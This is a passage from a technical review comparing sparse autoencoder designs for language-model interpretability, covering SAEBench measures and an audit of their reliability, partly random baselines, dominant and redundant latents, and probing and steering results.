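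These benchmarks don't fairly test signed strengths. Concepts in SynthSAEBench and in the data of Korznikov and colleagues never have negative strengths, so a signed latent has no opposite values of one concept to combine. We also can't tell from the published scores how to treat dense latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't separately score the SynthSAEBench concepts that occur on a large share of inputs.

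The evidence most clearly supports changing how autoencoders learn. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they allocate the same budget, yet one found nearly every direction in the equal-frequency data and the other almost none. More training of the same kind doesn't seem to help, since Plascencia doubled the number of updates in one setting and recovered no more concepts. A better encoder may not be enough either. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers kept a trained dictionary but replaced its encoder with a step-by-step search. The gap in recovery remained, which suggests that the problem lies in the learned directions.

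## Whether new designs do better on real models

Tests on real models have no known concepts to check against, so they use substitute measures, such as how well one latent detects French text. Most of these tests come from one collection, SAEBench, and Matryoshka autoencoders lead on more than half of its measures. However, a 2026 audit found two of those measures unreliable, and most tests of practical use have covered only standard designs.

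### What SAEBench measures

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs under equal conditions. Five were L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The other two were Gated, which decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and p-annealing, which starts from the L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like a count of active latents. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with L0 from 20 to 1,000. All the autoencoders trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

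There are eight measures:

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put the rebuilt activations into the model and check how well it still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | One language model describes a latent, and another uses the description to predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts by profession, sentiment, language and so on, using one latent or a few |
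| Absorption | Find how much of a word's first-letter information comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter |
| RAVEL | Swap latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French |
| Unlearning | Push biology latents to negative values and check that the model fails questions on dangerous biology but not on other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Delete gender latents and check whether a biased classifier gets better at recognising professions |
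| Targeted probe perturbation | Delete the latents for one class and check that only that class's classifier suffers |

Several of these scores are easy to misread. Loss recovered compares the model's prediction loss with its original activations ($H$), with the rebuilt ones ($\hat H$) and with all activations at that layer set to zero ($H_0$):

$$\frac{H_0 - \hat H}{H_0 - H}.$$

Setting a layer to zero ruins the model, so the denominator is large. If $H = 2.5$, $\hat H = 2.6$ and $H_0 = 12.5$, the score is 0.99, although a model with a loss of 2.6 is noticeably less capable than one with a loss of 2.5.

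The interpretability test has a high baseline. For each latent, the judge sees 14 passages, 10 of which are random and usually don't activate the latent. A judge that always answered "no" would therefore score about 0.71.

The absorption score differs from the one Chanin and colleagues introduced, which counted a case only when all the main latents were silent and did not work in later layers. In the new version, let $M$ be the amount that the main latents contribute along the letter's direction and $A$ the amount that other latents contribute. The score for a word is

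$$\frac{A}{A + M},$$

so a word with $M = 1.5$ and $A = 0.5$ scores 0.25, where the old test would have found nothing. By default the new test includes every active latent with a positive component along the letter's direction, however small, so accidental overlaps also raise the score. Rates from the two versions aren't comparable.

### Matryoshka's lead and what it costs

On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, the Matryoshka SAE had the best scores on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and both deletion tests. Karvonen and colleagues put its margin at 30 to 40 per cent on absorption and spurious correlation removal, where the differences were clearest.

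These gains came with worse reconstruction. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka, with p-annealing and L1 last. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the differences among the first five mostly disappeared.

Matryoshka's lead doesn't hold in every setting. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than other designs, and L1 autoencoders scored highest on probing with a single latent. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no advantage at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. Probing scores differed little between designs, though all were well above the 0.65 that a single entry of the raw activation achieved.

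Widening the dictionary improved interpretability and reconstruction for every design. But, much as Bussmann and colleagues had found, it made most designs worse on absorption and on removing spurious correlations, while Matryoshka got only slightly worse on absorption and generally got better at removing spurious correlations. These results seem to count against the view that larger dictionaries will solve the problem, but the comparison used the same range of L0 at every width, and a tight limit on active latents may be partly responsible. Peng and colleagues traced splitting mainly to such a limit, and a higher L0 also reduced absorption in SAEBench.

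Among the 2026 comparisons, *C2R* confirms the lead on absorption, but Dalili and Mahdavi found the opposite in their first-letter scores on GPT-2 small.

### An audit of the measures

In May 2026 Chanin audited six of the SAEBench tests. One was a newer version of sparse probing, added after SAEBench was published. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes the classifier on held-out parts of the data.

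He began by repeating each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with different random seeds. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, then two autoencoders tested once each must differ by about

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level. The $\sqrt 2$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for estimating $s$ from only five runs.

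Next, he trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 28 points during training, assuming that a measure of quality should rise as training continues. Finally, he trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on SynthSAEBench, whose concepts are known, and checked whether autoencoders that recovered the concepts' directions better also scored higher. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so he could not include them in this test.

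| Test | Score on the Gemma Scope autoencoder | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with recovery of directions | Trend during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested | rises |
| Probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | rises |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable | rises |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable | rises |
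| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | falls for both BatchTopK autoencoders |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | rises |

Chanin advises against using the last two tests. With 10 latents, targeted probe perturbation is so noisy that the smallest reliable difference between scores is larger than the score itself, and its scores were unrelated to true quality in the synthetic data. With 50 or more latents, its scores fell during training for all four autoencoders.

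How well spurious correlation removal tracks true quality depends heavily on the settings, although it looks acceptable in the table. The correlation was 0.65 when the test deleted 10 latents and −0.64 when it deleted 500, so with 500 the better autoencoders tended to score lower. Even with 10, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin changed how often concepts occurred or how much their strengths varied, the correlation with 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

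Deleting many latents probably lowers the scores of good dictionaries. If one latent represents gender perfectly, deleting the other 499 can only remove information that the classifier needs.

The fall in scores during training is weaker evidence against the test than the perfect dictionary's poor score, which absorption can't explain. Training produces absorption, so a concept could really become harder to delete as an autoencoder trains. With 20 latents, the number in Karvonen and colleagues' main results, scores fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders but rose slightly for the Matryoshka one with $k = 50$. This is the pattern we would expect if absorption were growing.

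The audit weakens earlier claims for several designs. Bussmann and colleagues used these two deletion tests as their main evidence that Matryoshka latents are better for editing, and the editing rankings of OrtSAE and C2R are also based on them. Noise may also explain why different settings scored best on the two tests when Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tuned the weighting of Matryoshka's levels.

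Probing performed best. It correlated with true quality in the synthetic data, and the 113-dataset version distinguished the BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders throughout training. But probing scores can be too close to the maximum to show differences in quality. With 16 latents, almost every autoencoder trained on the synthetic data detected single concepts with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although some had recovered the concepts' directions much better than others.

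### Telling similar designs apart

Most papers on new designs compare autoencoders that differ much less than BatchTopK and Matryoshka do. To imitate these comparisons, Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka that differed only in how many inner dictionaries each training step used, from one to four. He trained each variant from three random seeds. For each of 34 scores, he calculated how much of the variation came from the variant and how much came from the seed or from when it was tested.

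The variant explained more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven were basic statistics that Chanin groups under reconstruction, such as squared error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL and the 113-dataset probing test with one latent and with five. In another 12 scores, the variant explained at least a tenth of the variation, which noise would do about 2 per cent of the time.

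The remaining 15 scores showed no detectable difference between variants. They may still be good measures, since the four variants may be about equally good in the respects those scores cover. But if someone trains each variant once and picks the winner on such a score, the choice mostly depends on the luck of the random seed. The average rank correlation between the scores was also low, at 0.44 for the four very different autoencoders and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants.

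Chanin did not audit the absorption score, because it is meant to diagnose one fault rather than measure overall quality. The score's noise seems manageable, at least for large differences. In the *C2R* comparison, the gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka was about six times the larger of their spreads across training runs, so Matryoshka's lead is clearly not luck. We know much less about whether a low score on first letters means less absorption of the concepts people want to monitor.

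### Autoencoders with random parts

A measure can be precise and still give high scores to an autoencoder that has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on real activations by preventing part of the autoencoder from learning. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
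- The soft-frozen decoder may change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. After every training step, the researchers move any direction that has strayed too far back to the limit.

In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.69 on probing with one latent, against 0.72 for the trained autoencoders, and 0.73 on causal editing (measured with RAVEL), against 0.72.

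These figures do not all come from the same baseline. The results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, show the differences:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
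| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched full training at editing but not at probing, and the frozen decoder came close at probing but not at editing. Across two models, three layers, two designs and several versions of the baselines, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So training helps, but less than one would expect if it replaced meaningless latents with meaningful ones.

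The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because training can still change its directions substantially. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept perpendicular to that value, and in 2,304 dimensions almost every concept is nearly perpendicular to a random direction. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible cosine to about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops are better evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' argument than the main result is.

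Chanin's audit included a harsher version of the same check. He took a trained Gemma Scope autoencoder and either shuffled its decoder directions among the latents or replaced all its weights with random ones, keeping L0 the same:

| Version | Probing, 113-dataset test, five latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
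| Random weights | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Shuffling makes no difference to probing or interpretability scores because both use only the encoder. A latent can therefore do well on both even if its direction is unrelated to its concept, and steering with that direction will then produce some other effect. The random version's interpretability score is about what a judge would get by always answering "no". On RAVEL, random weights did far worse than any of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, presumably because each of those baselines had at least one trainable part.

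Korznikov and colleagues ran their baselines on real activations for L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, but not for Matryoshka. It is therefore unclear whether Matryoshka, the design with the best SAEBench scores, would beat its own partly random version by a wider margin than the other designs did. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train all three baselines on the same data and compare them on the same measures, with several seeds where possible.

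### The latents that do most of the work

Average scores can also hide faults in the latents that matter most. SAEBench's interpretability test picks latents at random and weights them equally, although some contribute far more to the reconstructed activation than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a latent's dominance as its average share of the total strength on an input. Across the more than 600 autoencoders in the study, the ten latents that fired most often typically supplied about 8 per cent of the total strength, and in some autoencoders over 30 per cent.

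They also replaced the usual interpretability question. Their judge reads a latent's description and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high part of the latent's range, and ranks the passages by how strongly the latent fires. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. This test catches descriptions that say when a latent fires but not how strongly. In a check with 80 synthetic latents, the correct description always scored higher on the new test than one with the middle and high strengths reversed. On the usual yes-or-no tests, it scored higher for at most 22 of the 80.

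The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8 per cent, and the rest averaged 64.1 per cent. The difference is small, and about a third of the autoencoders did not show it. But it persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire equally often, so dense latents don't fully explain it.

| Design | Most dominant quarter (%) | Least dominant quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P-annealing | 67.1 | 72.3 |
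| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 60.6 |
| L1 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 |

The table does not rank the designs fairly, because their settings differed and L0 was high for Gated and JumpReLU. Still, it provides no evidence that Matryoshka's dominant latents are easier to describe than BatchTopK's. P-annealing, which did poorly at reconstruction in SAEBench, ranked first.

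Dominant latents were also more often redundant. Two latents count as redundant here if their decoder directions have a cosine above 0.7. The most dominant quarter of latents in a typical autoencoder had 1.64 times the average number of redundant partners. Some of these pairs show what Zhang and Wang call sharding, in which two latents add nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts.

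In a TopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M, for example, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. The first latent fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. When the researchers added each direction to the same prompts, both raised the score of the word "aim" by similar amounts.

Sharding resembles splitting, but the pieces need not be narrower versions of one concept that a person would recognise. The absorption score would miss sharding unless it affected first letters. The penalties on similar directions in OrtSAE and C2R target this kind of pair, but Zhang and Wang did not test those designs.

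### Detecting concepts in practice

SAEBench mostly compares autoencoders with one another, but someone who wants to detect a concept also needs to know whether an autoencoder beats a simpler tool. Karvonen and colleagues found that simpler tools did better on several SAEBench tasks.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), on which the 113-dataset test is based, examined whether latents improve probing. It compared classifiers trained on a few selected latents with plain logistic regression on the raw activations, under conditions in which latents might be expected to help, such as few labelled examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Chanin reports that the classifiers built on latents did worse in all of these conditions. The main tests used standard autoencoders.

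Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a safety-relevant probing task. When they published their negative results, they also said they had decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Their experiments also used standard designs, so they don't show how a Matryoshka or block-based dictionary would have done.

Lower absorption might not have changed the outcome, though. Absorption hurts most when a user relies on one latent. Somebody with labelled examples can train a classifier on several latents, and it can treat either the "starts with S" latent or the "short" latent as evidence that a word starts with S. A classifier trained on raw activations avoids the problem. A better dictionary is most useful to people without labels, and the probing comparisons don't cover that case.

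Narayanaswamy and colleagues came closest to testing a successor on a practical detection task. They used the latents of Matryoshka autoencoders trained on masked text to classify unfamiliar data, and found a small improvement. Masking affects more than absorption, so the improvement may have another cause.

### Steering in practice

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested steering, which here means making a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the request and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0. Sparse autoencoders did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than a direction calculated as the difference between average activations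 with and without the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the fault lay partly in the choice of latents. *AxBench* had relied on descriptions written by a language model, which say what makes a latent fire but may not match what it does to the output. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled latents with the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. The steps were:

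1. Treat each latent as a detector that counts a post as positive if the latent fires on more than a certain share of its tokens.
2. Score each pairing of latent and tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is, and ignore tags with fewer than 50 posts.
3. Drop latents that seem to have little effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best remaining pairs on each forum.

They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one for all. They used ordinary Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents. On several forums, steering with these autoencoders scored about as well as the *AxBench* result for LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting was still better.

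Jørgensen and Hansen improved on the original result, but the comparison with LoRA favors their result. They kept the latents that best fitted their tags, which were simple, common topics. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the original concepts, so the topics were probably easier. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts. A fair test would train LoRA on the new topics too.

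The rating for including the concept is more convincing, because the latents scored nearly as high on it as prompting did on the same topics. A latent with the right label therefore seems to affect the model as the label suggests. Leaving out the third step, which checks a latent's effect on the output, made only a modest difference.

L0 made little difference to steering either. The main results used autoencoders with an L0 of about 10, and versions with a higher L0 steered about as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect such a low L0 to damage every latent. Either the damage is too small to matter for steering towards common topics, or choosing the best 50 pairs leaves out the most damaged latents.

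Jørgensen and Hansen think steering with latents is mainly useful in research, where a successful intervention confirms that a latent's label is right. They call the method "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for deployed models.

### Whether less absorption helps a user

Only two of these practical results involve a successor design:

| Work | Task | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Classifying text with few, noisy or shifted data | Standard | Worse than plain probes |
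| Smith and colleagues | Probing relevant to safety | Standard | Worse than simple baselines |
| *AxBench* | Steering towards a concept | Standard | Worse than prompting and a difference of averages |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Steering towards a common topic | Standard, with better labels | Close to LoRA, worse than prompting |
| Narayanaswamy and colleagues | Classifying unfamiliar text | Matryoshka with masked text | Better than unmasked, worse than plain probes |
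| Zhu and colleagues | Steering on harmful requests | AbsTopK | Better than TopK, about level with a direction from labelled examples |

AbsTopK changes the sign rule and wasn't meant to reduce absorption, so its result isn't evidence about whether lower absorption helps. The other evidence comes from the masking experiment and SAEBench. In the masking experiment, the gain was small and plain probes still did better. In SAEBench, Matryoshka had less absorption and did better on probing and editing, but SAEBench can't separate the effect of lower absorption from the nested loss's other effects. Its two deletion tests are also no longer good evidence. The remaining support is Matryoshka's lead on probing and RAVEL, but partly random autoencoders also score close to trained ones on both tests.

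None of this evidence shows that lower absorption has improved a task users care about. Absorption should do harm when a user without labelled examples monitors a single general latent, such as one for deception or fraud, and needs it to fire on unusual cases as well as typical ones. The tests rarely involve that situation, so they don't rule out a benefit.

One could test this by training BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders at the same L0, choosing each general latent from its description alone, and counting the specific kinds of fraud it misses at a fixed false-alarm rate. The most useful baseline would be a language model reading the text, since that needs no labels either.
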